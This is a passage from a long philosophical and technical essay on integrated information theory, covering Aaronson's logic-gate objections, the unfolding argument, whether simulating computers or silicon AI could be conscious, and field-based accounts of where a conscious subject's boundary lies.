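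Aaronson proved that this holds at any size. His proof uses n units, with arithmetic that wraps round at a prime p sufficiently larger than n. A division with m units on its smaller side has a total of 2m log₂ p, which is 2 log₂ p per unit whatever m is. All the divisions tie, and the recipe doesn't specify which one to use, so Φ could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p.

To break the tie, Aaronson changed the machine so that it computes only half of the values and stores each one in two units. The weakest division then keeps both copies of every value on the same side, and Φ is (n/2) log₂ p, half of the information the machine can hold. He had halved the mixing to get a large, well-defined Φ, which he took as a sign that the definition was fragile. With about 10¹⁴ units, which he thought existing computers could manage, the machine's Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain.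 Yet it only evaluates polynomials, an operation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors.

No physical unit could read 10¹⁴ others directly, but Aaronson argues that a circuit with only three wires per gate could still have a high Φ. Its gates would form an expander graph, a network in which any group of gates feeds a somewhat larger group until it reaches them all, so there is no bottleneck at which to divide it. He didn't prove that such a circuit has a high Φ, but he felt safe in asserting that someone could design one that does.

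Another possible defence is that these circuits turn an input into an output and stop, so they have no loops and their φs is zero under the current theory. Aaronson responds by feeding each output back in as the next input. Every unit of the polynomial machine then affects every other in a single step, which puts the whole machine in one strongly connected component (SCC) with a very short round trip. It meets the wiring condition of the Unity Postulate more easily than any brain does. Sendall could exclude it only by appealing to functional adequacy.

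### The same objection in IIT 4.0

IIT has changed a good deal since 2014, but the objection is easy to restate. Suppose that each of n on/off gates, where n is even, is an XOR gate, which turns on at the next step if an odd number of the other gates are on now. Replacing even one input to an XOR gate with a coin flip makes the gate's output a coin flip too, so cutting one input does as much damage as cutting them all. A cut that disrupts k perfect gates therefore destroys k ibits.

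Cutting all of a gate's inputs disrupts it with the smallest loss per possible connection severed. Doing this to one gate loses 1 ibit for n − 1 connections, and doing it to every gate loses n ibits for n(n − 1) connections, so the rate is the same. In IIT, ties are broken in favour of the larger loss, so φs is n ibits. Under the opposite rule, it would be 1 ibit. The ambiguity that Aaronson found therefore remains, although the theory now has a convention for resolving it.

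The refinement by Mayner, Marshall and Tononi makes a big difference. When every gate is perfect, the next state is certain and φs falls to zero. If each gate gives the right output with probability η, φs is

min{n ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η},

which is Tanabe's formula for rings with n in place of 2 in the first term. The best possible score then grows very slowly with size.

| XOR gates | φs before the refinement, perfect gates | φs after it, perfect gates | φs after it, at the best reliability |
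|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 15.9 |
| 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 0 | 41 |

Doubling the number of gates adds less than 1 ibit to the figure in the last column, but the figure still has no upper limit, so a milder form of Aaronson's complaint still applies. The refinement also gives IIT's proponents an answer about DVD players, whose circuits almost never make mistakes. The answer is strange, because it implies that a circuit with the right wiring would begin to have experiences if its parts became slightly faulty.

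In IIT, the amount of experience depends on Φ, not φs. In the six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, the causes and effects of the subsets have more than 1.5 million relations. The number of subsets doubles with every extra unit, so Φ can grow much faster than φs. The calculation does not depend on whether a lattice does anything useful.

### The blank wall

In the title of his 14-page reply, Tononi advised Aaronson to stare at a blank wall and reconsider. He accepted the conclusion and, according to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, went further, saying that expanders were unnecessary because a flat square grid of XOR gates could be conscious. Aaronson explained that cutting a square grid of n gates in half severs about √n links, so Φ grows with the size of the grid. Cutting a row of gates severs only a link or two, however long the row is, so its Φ stays tiny.

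Tononi argued that even an experience of a blank wall has structure. It contains every point on the wall, each left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. People take this structure for granted because it is part of nearly everything they see. He proposed that something physical must specify all these relations through its causal powers, and that a grid does so.

Grasso, Haun and Tononi later developed this idea in *Of maps and grids*, using two model networks. Both represent where a stimulus is and move the eye to fixate it, and they are functionally equivalent in these tasks. Only one has sideways connections between neighbouring units, like a cortical map. They argue that only this network has a cause–effect structure that can account for our experience of space as extended.

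Aaronson remarked that it may feel like something to see a wall without feeling like anything to be one. This partly misses Tononi's point, because the grid in his argument corresponds to the part of the visual cortex that supports seeing the wall. If a grid of neurons supports the experience of space in a person, a similar grid elsewhere might support a similar experience. One commenter on Aaronson's blog added that such a grid would experience only extended space, not pain or the smell of roses, so its consciousness might matter little morally.

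Aaronson's better objection is that, by the same reasoning, a row of gates should experience one-dimensional space. Someone who looks at a rope also has a structured experience, in which some points lie to the left of others or between them. IIT's proponents can reply that the right structure is not enough, because a system must also be one thing, and a long row is easy to cut. Aaronson asks why a grid counts as integrated enough, since its Φ becomes a vanishing fraction of its total information as it grows. But IIT has no such threshold and counts even a ring of units as a subject.

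### Thermometers and kettles

Tononi and Aaronson disagree most deeply over how to test a theory of consciousness. Tononi argued that a theory should be tested against facts, not common sense, and pointed out that people once thought it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson agrees that science can overturn intuitions, but thinks it cannot overturn those about the cases that give a word its meaning. If a new theory of temperature implied that boiling water was colder than ice, we would conclude that the theory was about something other than temperature. In his view, a theory that implies a grid of logic gates is conscious is likewise about something other than consciousness.

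A commenter, Adam McKenty, questioned the comparison. People can feel heat in many objects, but each of us observes consciousness directly in only one. If we could detect heat only in an electric kettle, we might infer that hot things need a plug and a switch. We might then make good predictions about other kettles, yet we would insist that a frying pan could never be hot. Our confidence that grids are not conscious might be a similar mistake. Aaronson accepted the point, but replied that we recognise observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence, in many systems, and that a solution to his problem has to fit those signs.

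McKenty's argument weakens the intuition that a grid has no experience, but it gives no reason to believe that a grid has any, so proponents need independent evidence. Tononi cited evidence that people can lose the cerebellum with little effect on their consciousness. Aaronson objected that Tononi could not take it as established that the cerebellum is unconscious while refusing to let anyone do the same for a grid of gates. Perhaps the cerebellum has a rich experience of its own that is never expressed in speech.

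Another commenter offered a good reply on Tononi's behalf. Medical evidence shows that the cerebellum contributes little to the consciousness that people can report, and IIT passes this test because it implies that the cerebellum lies outside the complex that supports that consciousness. But the test concerns where one reporting subject's boundary lies, and doesn't show whether something that can't report has an experience. The evidence therefore supports IIT's account of the human brain more than it supports the claim that the grid is conscious.

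Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) argue in *The integrated information theory of consciousness* that Φ measures how effectively a network of specialised parts transfers information across the whole, and that IIT's proponents have mistaken this for consciousness. They say the theory attributes consciousness to large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. They regard these implications as evidence against the theory, and complain that its proponents embrace them instead.

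The exclusion postulate rules out a conscious social network, provided that each person's brain has a higher φs than the network. It is less able to rule out a conscious power grid, whose parts do not have a higher φs than the whole. The perturbational complexity index may work so well at the bedside because a conscious human brain needs widespread communication between specialised areas, even if consciousness is not identical to that communication. Aaronson likewise allowed that a large Φ might be one of many necessary conditions for consciousness.

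Pautz (2018) does not find objections like Aaronson's decisive. He finds IIT very attractive because it offers the kind of simple, elegant theory that anyone who wants to link consciousness to the physical world needs. Simplicity could outweigh a few odd implications if the theory had been well confirmed elsewhere, but the Cogitate results give it mixed support at best.

### A computer that copies a circuit

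A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that, under IIT, a large grid of logic gates could be highly conscious while an ordinary computer simulating the same grid would not be.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of small systems made of simple on/off units. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory as data, and it simulates the other exactly. The two are functionally equivalent, but according to IIT they are not equivalent in experience.

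The ring of three units shows where the difference comes from. In the ring, A acts directly on B. A computer simulating the ring stores the states of A, B and C in three small units of memory called registers. To find B's next state, it looks up B's rule in memory, which directs it to A's register, and copies the value there into B's register. It then uses the same lookup circuits to update C and A. At the end of the round, the registers hold the same states as the ring's units would. But the connection from A to B exists only as a route through shared circuits, and the rules in memory determine that route.

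The computer has its own causal graph, which need not resemble the ring's. In a simple design, a clock drives every part and the program stays fixed while it runs. The clock receives no signals back, so it forms a strongly connected component (SCC) by itself. Each program cell also forms its own SCC, because it sends signals to the lookup circuits but its only input is its own state. The registers and the lookup circuits form a loop, since the registers determine the result and the result goes back into the registers. An ordinary computer can also overwrite its memory, which adds return arrows from the circuits to the cells. Most of the machine may then lie in a single SCC.

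Signals inside a computer travel around such loops in far less than 100 milliseconds, so the computer also satisfies the round-trip version of the Unity Postulate. The postulate therefore neither rules out that the computer is conscious nor implies that it is.

IIT's exclusion postulate does provide an answer. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch suspected in 2014 that a computer simulating a brain would break down into many tiny complexes, each existing at the very fast pace of the computer's clock, because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. A memory cell holds its own value most of the time, and in the eight-unit network that Marshall and colleagues analysed, a unit whose input came mainly from itself had a higher φs than a cluster of five units. Small self-sustaining parts can have a higher φs than the larger systems that contain them, which prevents those systems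 from being subjects.

The result does not depend on which system the computer simulates. Loading a new program changes the states in the computer's memory but not its wiring. This alone doesn't guarantee that the fragments stay small, because φs also depends on the system's current state, but Findlay and colleagues demonstrate that their conclusion holds regardless of the simulated system's function. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the same claim about computers in general. Its argument also implies that a silicon brain could be conscious if its physical causal structure was very similar to a natural brain's.

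Findlay and colleagues say that a digital computer could possibly simulate even the neurons of our brains without having our experience. Their results come from tiny circuits, which leaves some doubt about whether they extend that far, but the break-up is due to the design of the hardware, and a bigger memory would not prevent it. The more serious doubt is whether IIT's measure is the right one.

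Mayner, Marshall and Tononi's refinement gives an even more negative result. Suppose a chip has ten billion gates, each of which gives the wrong output once in 10¹⁵ steps. The chance of any error in a step is then about one in 100,000, so the next state is almost certain. Differentiation, and therefore φs, cannot exceed about 0.000014 ibits for the whole chip or any part of it. The gates' reliability alone imposes this limit, however they are wired. The limit would also apply to a reliable silicon copy of a brain's wiring, so a proponent of the theory who thinks that such a copy could be conscious has to find enough noise in it, or describe it in larger units or longer time steps.

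### Simulated stars and replaced neurons

Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star. Simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer, and they think simulating a brain likewise does not produce consciousness. A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, can answer that a simulated calculator really adds. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like gravity or more like addition, so neither comparison can settle it.

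*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) challenges IIT's verdict with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with digital devices that respond just as the neurons did. She behaves as before and says she feels the same. But if a conventional computer takes over the work of more and more neurons, IIT implies that her consciousness must end at some stage, and she could never tell anyone.

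IIT's proponents can say that it matters how the surgeons replace the neurons. The causal structure might survive if each neuron had its own device, connected to the others as the neuron was, but not if one computer simulated them all. This reply is consistent, but the woman's reports would stay the same in both cases, just as discovering one more ballot left reports unchanged in Schwitzgebel's election. Her sincere conviction that she is conscious would have the same immediate cause before and after she lost her experience.

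Some functionalists want equivalence to require more than matching inputs and outputs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) develops a test that also depends on a system's internal organisation. The test distinguishes a network with loops from a loop-free network that gives the same answers, but leaves open the case of stored-program computers. A functionalist who adopts such a test can agree with IIT that some behavioural duplicates lack consciousness without accepting that a simulated brain must lack it too.

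### Unfolding a network

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues used the separation of structure from behaviour to argue against IIT and any other theory that says consciousness requires loops. They called this the unfolding argument, after a way of turning a network with loops into one without them.

To reproduce ten steps of the behaviour of the ring of three, we build eleven layers of three units each, one for the starting state and one for each step. We give the first layer the ring's initial state. Each unit in a later layer copies the appropriate unit in the layer before, with the same reliability as in the ring. The second layer then has the same probabilities as the ring after one step, the third layer as the ring after two, and so on. If the ring received signals from outside or produced an output at some step, we would connect these to the corresponding layer. Every connection points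 forward, so the unfolded network has no loops and its φs is zero.

A brain has about 85 billion neurons. If they updated every millisecond, unfolding the brain into a loop-free copy would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ units for one minute of activity. The copy would then stop, because signals pass through each layer only once. Nobody will build such a network, but the argument below only requires that it be possible.

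1. Scientists learn about other people's experiences from what they do, which includes what they say.
2. For any network with loops and any finite period, some loop-free network gives the same responses to the same inputs.
3. An experimenter who relies on responses would therefore obtain the same results from both networks.
4. A theory that requires loops implies that one network may be conscious and the other cannot be.
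5. So either the theory is false, or no experiment based on responses could show that it is true.

The argument applies to Sendall's postulate as much as to IIT, since an unfolded network has no SCC with more than one unit. Whether it applies to other neurobiological theories is less clear, because *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* says it is a matter of interpretation whether they require a particular causal implementation. The argument doesn't apply to global workspace theory if the theory describes an algorithm that an unfolded network could run, but it does if the physical competition between coalitions of neurons is essential.

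A system that isn't strongly connected can sometimes match the output of one that is, with no limit on time. For example, two on/off units can count to four and start again, lighting a lamp on every fourth step. In one design, A copies B and B does the opposite of A, so the pair runs through the states 00, 01, 11 and 10. In the other, B switches at every step and A switches whenever B is on, which gives 00, 01, 10 and 11. The lamp lights on 00 in both, so watching it would never reveal which design was running. The first design is a ring, and with perfect gates it has a φs of 2 by the original IIT 4.0 measure. In the second, B affects A but A never affects B, so φs is zero.

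After the refinement, both perfect counters have a φs of zero. Only a noisy ring has a positive φs, and the two designs would then make different patterns of mistakes. The general argument against the theory still applies, because unfolding reproduces a network's noise along with its normal behaviour.

### What reports can still test

*What we are is more than what we do* gives IIT's most direct reply, arguing that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does, so functional criteria can't decide whether a system is conscious. Proponents begin from their own experience, which they don't know about by watching their own behaviour. A critic will say that this concedes the main point, because a theory may start from introspection, but its claims about neurons still need evidence, and most of that evidence is what people report under different conditions.

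Proponents can do better by defending the use of reports. In ordinary human brains, what people say about their experience is good evidence of it, and researchers can compare these reports with changes in the brain as loops weaken in sleep or under anaesthesia. A theory that explains those observations well is somewhat more credible about stranger systems. No experiment has included an unfolded brain, so proponents have no reports from one to explain away.

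The unfolding argument may also rule out too many theories. A giant table listing a person's response to every possible history of inputs would match the person's behaviour for any finite period. If theories may not treat behavioural duplicates differently, then no theory can say that thought requires memory, attention or any other internal process, and few people who study the mind would accept that. Scientists can also look inside systems. An experimenter who disturbed one unit of the ring would see the effects return to that unit, while in the unfolded network they would travel forward and disappear.

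Inspecting the two networks can establish that one has loops and the other doesn't, but it can't show that the loops make a difference to experience. The argument doesn't refute a loop requirement, but it limits the evidence for one. Studies of human brains can show that consciousness goes with loops in creatures like us, but not whether it goes with the loops themselves or with the functions they perform. A computer can perform the same functions without the same loops, so confidence about machines depends more heavily on the theory than confidence about sleeping people does.

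### Silicon and the default position

Tononi and Boly hold that IIT's postulates are enough to prove that present-day computers would not match us in experience, even if they matched us in function. They think computers may soon do everything we do without experiencing anything. The proof is only as strong as the postulates, and the exclusion postulate, which plays a large part in breaking the computer into fragments, is the most disputed.

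The verdict concerns hardware. A large language model predicts text by passing signals forward through a series of layers, and the diagram of those layers has no loops. This is not grounds for ruling it out under IIT, because the layers describe the software, and the chips that run it have many physical loops. The same chips could also run a program with a loop in its diagram. IIT's proponents would give the same answer for both programs, and for a better language model on the same chips.

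In 2026 Anil Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and Tononi reached a similar conclusion in *Nature*. According to Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, they argue that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume this by default. Their reasons are that intelligence differs from consciousness, that the right computations may not be sufficient for consciousness, and that consciousness may depend on what a system is made of.

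Two of the three reach the conclusion for different reasons. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, and that artificial consciousness would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing. IIT, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, makes consciousness depend on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. A silicon chip with the right physical feedback could therefore be conscious on Tononi's theory and still fail Seth's test if it had nothing like a metabolism. Their agreement about today's machines provides less support than it would if they shared their reasons, and it may not hold for different hardware.

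Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, objects to how the three separate intelligence from consciousness. He quotes their definition of intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", which covers anything an experiment on a machine could measure. Experiments on people have linked consciousness to particular functions, such as making information widely available, monitoring one's own thoughts, and agency. If an AI system had all of these, the definition would count them as more intelligence. Fleming concludes that the argument rules out AI consciousness before any experiment begins.

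This is partly fair to IIT. No behaviour could persuade a proponent that a conventional computer is conscious, but an examination of its circuits could, if they turned out to form one large complex. The theory therefore has a physical test for machines, but the unfolding argument showed that it has no way to check that test against a machine's own reports.

Fleming thinks that the idea of consciousness as something separate from every function may be abandoned, like the "vital spark" that some nineteenth-century thinkers invoked to explain life. Biologists dropped it once they understood genetics, evolution and molecular biology, and no longer treat being alive as an extra ingredient. IIT's proponents would reply that vital force was a hypothesis meant to explain what organisms do, while experience is itself what needs explaining. The comparison works only if explaining the functions would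 leave nothing about experience unexplained.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces disagreements like this one to the level at which a theory describes a system. It distinguishes five levels: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. Aaronson's grid meets IIT's requirement for causal structure but exhibits almost no behaviour or computation. The simulated brain has the behaviour and the computation but, according to IIT, lacks the causal structure. A functionalist who takes computation as the critical level will say that the simulation is conscious and the grid is not.

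The researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, combine these levels in a statistical model that weights the evidence at each level by a person's confidence that it is the critical one. For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and the researchers warn that this range is not a measured probability. The result depends as much on confidence in the theories as on how the evidence is read. Someone convinced by IIT would put nearly all the weight on causal structure, where the answer for a conventional computer also depends on whether a theorist describes it gate by gate or in larger units over longer steps.

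## One brain described at several scales

The choice between single gates and larger units arises for brains too. A theorist has to draw a causal graph before finding its strongly connected components (SCCs), and the same piece of tissue can have different components depending on the nodes, arrows and window τ chosen.

### Changing the nodes

In the five-node graph that introduced SCCs, A, B and C form a ring, D and E form a pair, and a single arrow runs from C to D. If each node is a neuron, the graph has two SCCs. But suppose C and D lie in the same cortical column, a narrow cylinder of cells running through the thickness of the cortex, and an anatomist draws the column as one node. Signals then run from A to B, from B to the column, and from the column back to A, as well as both ways between the column and E. The whole graph is now one SCC, even though the connections between the neurons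 are the same.

Grouping nodes can merge components but never split them, because any path between nodes still exists after grouping. Coarse maps therefore tend to overstate strong connectivity. In the regional map of the mouse brain, every region had both incoming and outgoing links. But the neurons that bring signals into a region may not affect the neurons that send signals out, so a map of single neurons could split a component of the regional map into several.

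Molecules raise a different difficulty, because charged molecules push and pull on one another at a distance and a change in the electric field crosses a head within a few nanoseconds. If every such influence counted as an arrow, all the molecules in a brain would form one component over any time window a neuroscientist might choose, and that component would also include the skull and the person's chair. To avoid this, a theorist has to ignore influences weaker than some cut-off, and the boundary then depends on the cut-off chosen.

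The table shows roughly which parts of one human brain would belong to the same component under nine different descriptions. The entries for neurons and columns are extrapolations, since nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain.

| Nodes and arrows | τ = 1 ms | τ = 100 ms | τ = 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, with an arrow for any electrical influence | the whole head and its surroundings | the same | the same |
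| Neurons, with an arrow for a signal at a synapse | very few, since crossing one synapse takes about 1 ms | probably most neurons | most neurons, and the muscles and sense organs if the graph includes them |
| Cortical columns, with an arrow for a signal between columns | almost none | probably most columns | most columns, with the same additions |

### Lengthening the window

The window can change the number of components. For example, suppose signals between neuron groups P and Q take 20 milliseconds each way, and signals between groups R and S take 30. Signals from Q reach R in 60 milliseconds, but signals from S reach P only by a route that takes 300, perhaps through a movement of the hand.

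| Window τ | Components, if each arrow must fit in τ | Groups whose members can all make a round trip within τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | P, Q, R and S separately | P, Q, R and S separately |
| 100 ms | PQ and RS | PQ and RS |
| 350 ms | PQRS | PQ and RS |
| 1,000 ms | PQRS | PQRS |

When τ reaches 300 milliseconds, the arrow from S to P appears and the two components merge. The round-trip version of the Unity Postulate joins the groups only when τ reaches 410 milliseconds, the time a signal needs to go all the way round (20 + 60 + 30 + 300). Sendall's range for brains, 100 to 500 milliseconds, extends below and above both thresholds. Under his postulate, a single field cannot cover all four groups when τ is 100 milliseconds, but it can when τ is 500. The graph gives no reason to prefer either value.

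### The units that raise φs the most

IIT's proponents try to derive these choices from the theory. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) ask whether the units of consciousness are synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, and whether a unit's state matters over one millisecond, a hundred milliseconds or a second. They answer that the right description is the one that gives the system the highest φs, and they call the units in that description the system's intrinsic units.

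The procedure starts from micro units, the finest units that anyone could observe and manipulate. A theorist builds a macro unit from them by specifying four things:

1. which micro units it contains;
2. how many micro time steps make up one of its own steps;
3. which sequences of micro states count as "on" and which as "off";
4. which outside units may carry its influence to other units during a step.

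The fourth item matters because, over several small steps, an outside unit can relay a signal between two members of a system. In the ring of three, A and B without C scored zero over a single update, but a complete analysis would have to recheck that result over longer steps. In this framework, two macro units can't share a constituent or a relay, because that would count the same causal power twice.

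A candidate unit must also be integrated, with a higher φs than any smaller set inside it. It doesn't need a higher φs than the larger sets around it, because a unit is only a building block and doesn't have to be a subject. The theorist then compares whole systems built from such units and selects the one with the highest φs. Its units can differ in size and in the length of their time steps, so one subject could include both single neurons and columns.

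This removes the need to stipulate τ, but it leaves a huge number of possibilities to search. Two on/off units have four joint states, which a theorist can sort into "on" and "off" in seven different ways, ignoring which label is which. If the macro unit's step covers two micro steps, there are 16 sequences of states and 32,767 ways to sort them. Ten micro units over a single step allow about 10³⁰⁸ ways.

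Researchers have therefore carried out the search only on very small models. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) used the older measure, Φ, and showed that treating a group of elements as one, ignoring what goes on inside it, can give a higher value than describing every element. In a simple on/off model of the fission yeast cell cycle, Φ peaked at several scales. A biologist can treat each peak as a useful level of description. Under the exclusion postulate, however, grains compete just as overlapping systems do, and only the one with the highest peak can be a subject.

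The 2026 paper gives three simulated examples in which macro units raise φs. Mayner and colleagues repeated a two-unit example from an earlier version of that work to see whether the result held under their refinement. The units, A and B, are both off, and each turns on at the next step with probability p. If one were on, the other's chance of turning on would be 0.01 higher. If both were on, each would stay on with probability 1 − p. The proposed macro unit is on only when A and B are both on.

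With p at 0.05, the macro unit strongly influences its own future. When it is off, it stays off with probability about 0.997, and when it is on, it turns off with probability only 0.0975. A and B, taken as two units, affect each other very weakly in their present state, so the original φs was higher for the macro unit. Under the refinement, however, the macro unit's φs can be at most about 0.004 ibits because its next state is 99.7 per cent certain, and the two-unit description has the higher value. The macro unit has the higher value only when p is above 0.096.

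The units of this subject thus depend on how noisy it is. Changing p from 0.09 to 0.10, for example, replaces two units with one. The units also depend on which version of the formula is correct. This matters for experience because IIT derives the content of an experience from the causal powers of a subject's units and their combinations. Two units have three combinations, counting each unit alone, while a single macro unit has one.

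### Does a finest description exist?

For the search, Albantakis and colleagues assume that a system has a finite number of states, changes in discrete steps, and has units whose next states are independent given the system's present state. They also assume a complete description down to the smallest units, though they accept that no practical model will have one. Marshall and colleagues add that micro units must have exactly two states, because a unit that could distinguish three would need some inner mechanism and so would not be the finest. They apply the same limit to macro units, since extra states would bring in causal power that belongs to a finer level. The 2023 preprint of IIT 4.0 had allowed a neuron's state to be any spike count from 0 to 255.

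Physicists currently describe matter with continuous fields, which have no smallest part. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ is not well defined for general physical systems. With Anil Seth and others, they repeat the claim in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) and add that researchers have so far computed only proxies for the theory's measures, not approximations to them. To fit modern physics, the theory would need a new formulation in terms of continuous fields.

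One difficulty is that the noise IIT uses to cut connections can depend on how the input is described. A cut replaces a unit's input with every possible state at equal probability. For an on/off input, that means a coin flip, however one labels the states. But the input might instead be the strength of a field at some point, which can take any value from 0 to 10. If every strength is equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 5 is 50 per cent. A physicist could also describe the point by its energy, which is proportional to the square of the strength and runs from 0 to 100. If every energy is equally likely, the chance of a strength above 5 is 75 per cent. The two descriptions contain the same information but give different noise, so they can give different values of φs.

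Having finitely many systems also guarantees that one score is the highest, though two systems may share it. A continuous piece of matter contains infinitely many overlapping patches. Their scores could approach a limit that none of them reaches, just as there is no largest number below 1, and the exclusion postulate would then select no system.

IIT's proponents can answer that discreteness is a hypothesis about the world and that continuous fields may be only a convenient model of it. For Marshall and colleagues, the table of transition probabilities between states of the micro units is the physical universe, and the theory does not require space and time to be fundamental. This answer is consistent, but it makes IIT's universal claims depend on a guess about fundamental physics. A neuroscientist can't avoid the issue by starting from neurons, because showing that neurons are the intrinsic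 units of a brain requires showing that no finer description gives a higher φs.

### When two systems tie

Even with finite units, the calculation may not give a unique answer, an objection Jake Hanson and Sara Walker raised against IIT 3.0. Several steps require picking the best candidate, and when candidates tie, different picks can give the same system different values of Φ, even zero for one and a positive value for another. Whether the system is conscious would then depend on an arbitrary choice.

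IIT 4.0 has a rule for each kind of tie. If two cuts tie, the theorist chooses the one with the larger loss. If two possible causes or effects tie, the theorist chooses the one that yields more integrated information. If overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, Albantakis and colleagues choose the next best system that isn't tied, which is the kind of rule Mørch considers arbitrary.

The last rule can select a set of units that scores lower than its own subsets. Suppose that A and C each copy B, and that B copies A half the time and C half the time. All three are on, and all copying is correct three times in four. The pair AB has a φs of about 0.14, and so does BC, because the network is symmetrical. All three units together score about 0.09. The two pairs overlap at B and tie, so neither can be the subject, and the set of three is the subject instead. If B copied A 51 per cent of the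 time, AB would have the highest φs and would be the subject, without C.

The rules therefore resolve the objection that the theory gives no definite result, but the result may not be stable. Exact ties are common in textbook networks, where every connection strength is a round number. They must be rare in brains, where near-ties are the more likely problem.

### Closed loops in the brain's electromagnetic field

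A boundary that did not depend on a list of nodes would avoid much of this. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for one in the brain's electromagnetic field. They propose that a subject is a "topological pocket", a region that closed field lines briefly enclose. Topology concerns properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a loop is closed. Because a loop is either closed or not, a pocket would have a sharp edge, whereas field strength only fades with distance. They say that while a pocket lasts, it keeps energy in its own frequency range from crossing the edge.

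The proposal has other attractions. Electric fields influence the firing of nearby neurons, so a pocket could affect what a person does. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that having the highest φs makes no difference to how a system behaves. They also want a boundary on which all observers agree. According to relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so if a theory required parts of a brain to fire in exact synchrony, the unity of experience would depend on the observer's motion. For someone walking past, the disagreement is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds across the width of a brain, which matters only if the synchrony has to be perfect. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that an inexact threshold would need its own justification, and that topology needs none because it is the same in every frame of reference.

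That is true of a region of space and time once someone has specified it, but not of field lines in general. A charge at rest has an electric field and no magnetic field. Relative to someone walking past, the same charge is moving, and closed magnetic lines circle its path. If closed magnetic lines identified subjects, there could therefore be a subject relative to the walker but none relative to a person standing still.

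The Earth's magnetic field is a more practical problem, because it is thousands of times stronger than the fields that neurons produce. In the combined field, every line points roughly the way a compass does, and a line that always advances in one direction can't close. The total magnetic field inside a living brain therefore has none of the small closed loops the theory needs. A magnetic resonance scanner adds a far stronger field, yet people inside one still see pictures and report them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy can answer that a pocket has to be closed only within its own range of frequencies, which excludes a steady outside field. But then the theorist has to choose which frequencies count, much as a network theorist has to choose which nodes and arrows count.

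Gómez-Emilsson's later essay *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust* addresses some of these difficulties. It describes a problem with defining a boundary as the set of points where some quantity equals zero. If the laws depend only on how the quantity varies from place to place, adding a constant everywhere moves the boundary but changes nothing physical. He therefore requires features that don't depend on such choices, such as the winding number, which counts how many full turns a field's direction makes in one trip around a loop. The winding number is always a whole number, so small disturbances can't change it.

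The essay treats a pocket as a region of space and time, with a duration that Gómez-Emilsson guesses at tens of milliseconds. The philosopher David Pearce prefers femtoseconds, which are about ten trillion times shorter. Gómez-Emilsson leaves the duration to be measured, so the choice of time window is unsettled here too. He also concedes that even with a continuous field, someone must specify which part of spacetime and which kinds of activity in the field host consciousness.

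Subjects are easier to count if they are pockets than if they are programs. If a thin sheet is inserted into a computer made of water pipes so that it divides every pipe and valve lengthwise, two machines then run the same program side by side with no more water than before. Someone who thinks that running the program produces a subject must either accept that the sheet created a second one or explain why it didn't. Inserting a barrier into a vortex destroys or alters the vortex instead of producing two copies of it.

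Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that a brain may contain billions of pockets, each with some rudimentary experience. They suggest that only one encloses the activity of the brain's immediate memory, and that this gives a person a continuous experience at the human scale. Tononi and Boly similarly describe many tiny complexes outside the main one, which they call "ontological dust". Both theories imply that these small subjects exist, but nobody has evidence of them.

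The field theory is at least testable in principle. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose modeling the brain's field, looking for closed structures in it, and disrupting one with a targeted pulse. If that structure marks the boundary of experience, consciousness should briefly collapse rather than continue with different contents. Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges that researchers have yet to find the right field variable, show that its structures occur at the right scale in brains, or link them to changes in the unity of experience.

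### Every component a subject

Gómez-Emilsson has also sketched a model that takes a graph as given and counts every SCC in it as a subject. It appears in his earlier essay *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, under the name PageRank Monadology. Leibniz used the word "monad" for a simple substance with its own perspective on the universe, and PageRank is the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. The nodes are basic elements of experience, and the arrows show which elements influence which. The model repeats three steps:

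1. Divide the graph into SCCs. Each is one subject.
2. Within each SCC, run PageRank until the weights settle. Every node passes 85 per cent of its weight along its outgoing arrows in equal shares, and the component spreads the remaining 15 per cent evenly over its members.
3. Let nodes with little weight die out, let those with a lot produce new ones, and redraw some of the arrows according to the weights. This changes the SCCs for the next round.

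For example, suppose that A has arrows to B and C, B has an arrow to C, and C has an arrow to A. The weights settle at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. Each weight depends on the whole component, so adding an arrow anywhere inside it can change them all. Gómez-Emilsson wants a subject to be a whole of this kind, whose membership affects what its parts do next.

The model needs neither an exclusion postulate nor φs, because SCCs never overlap and are easy to compute. Unlike a complex, an SCC keeps its status even if a larger system has a higher φs.

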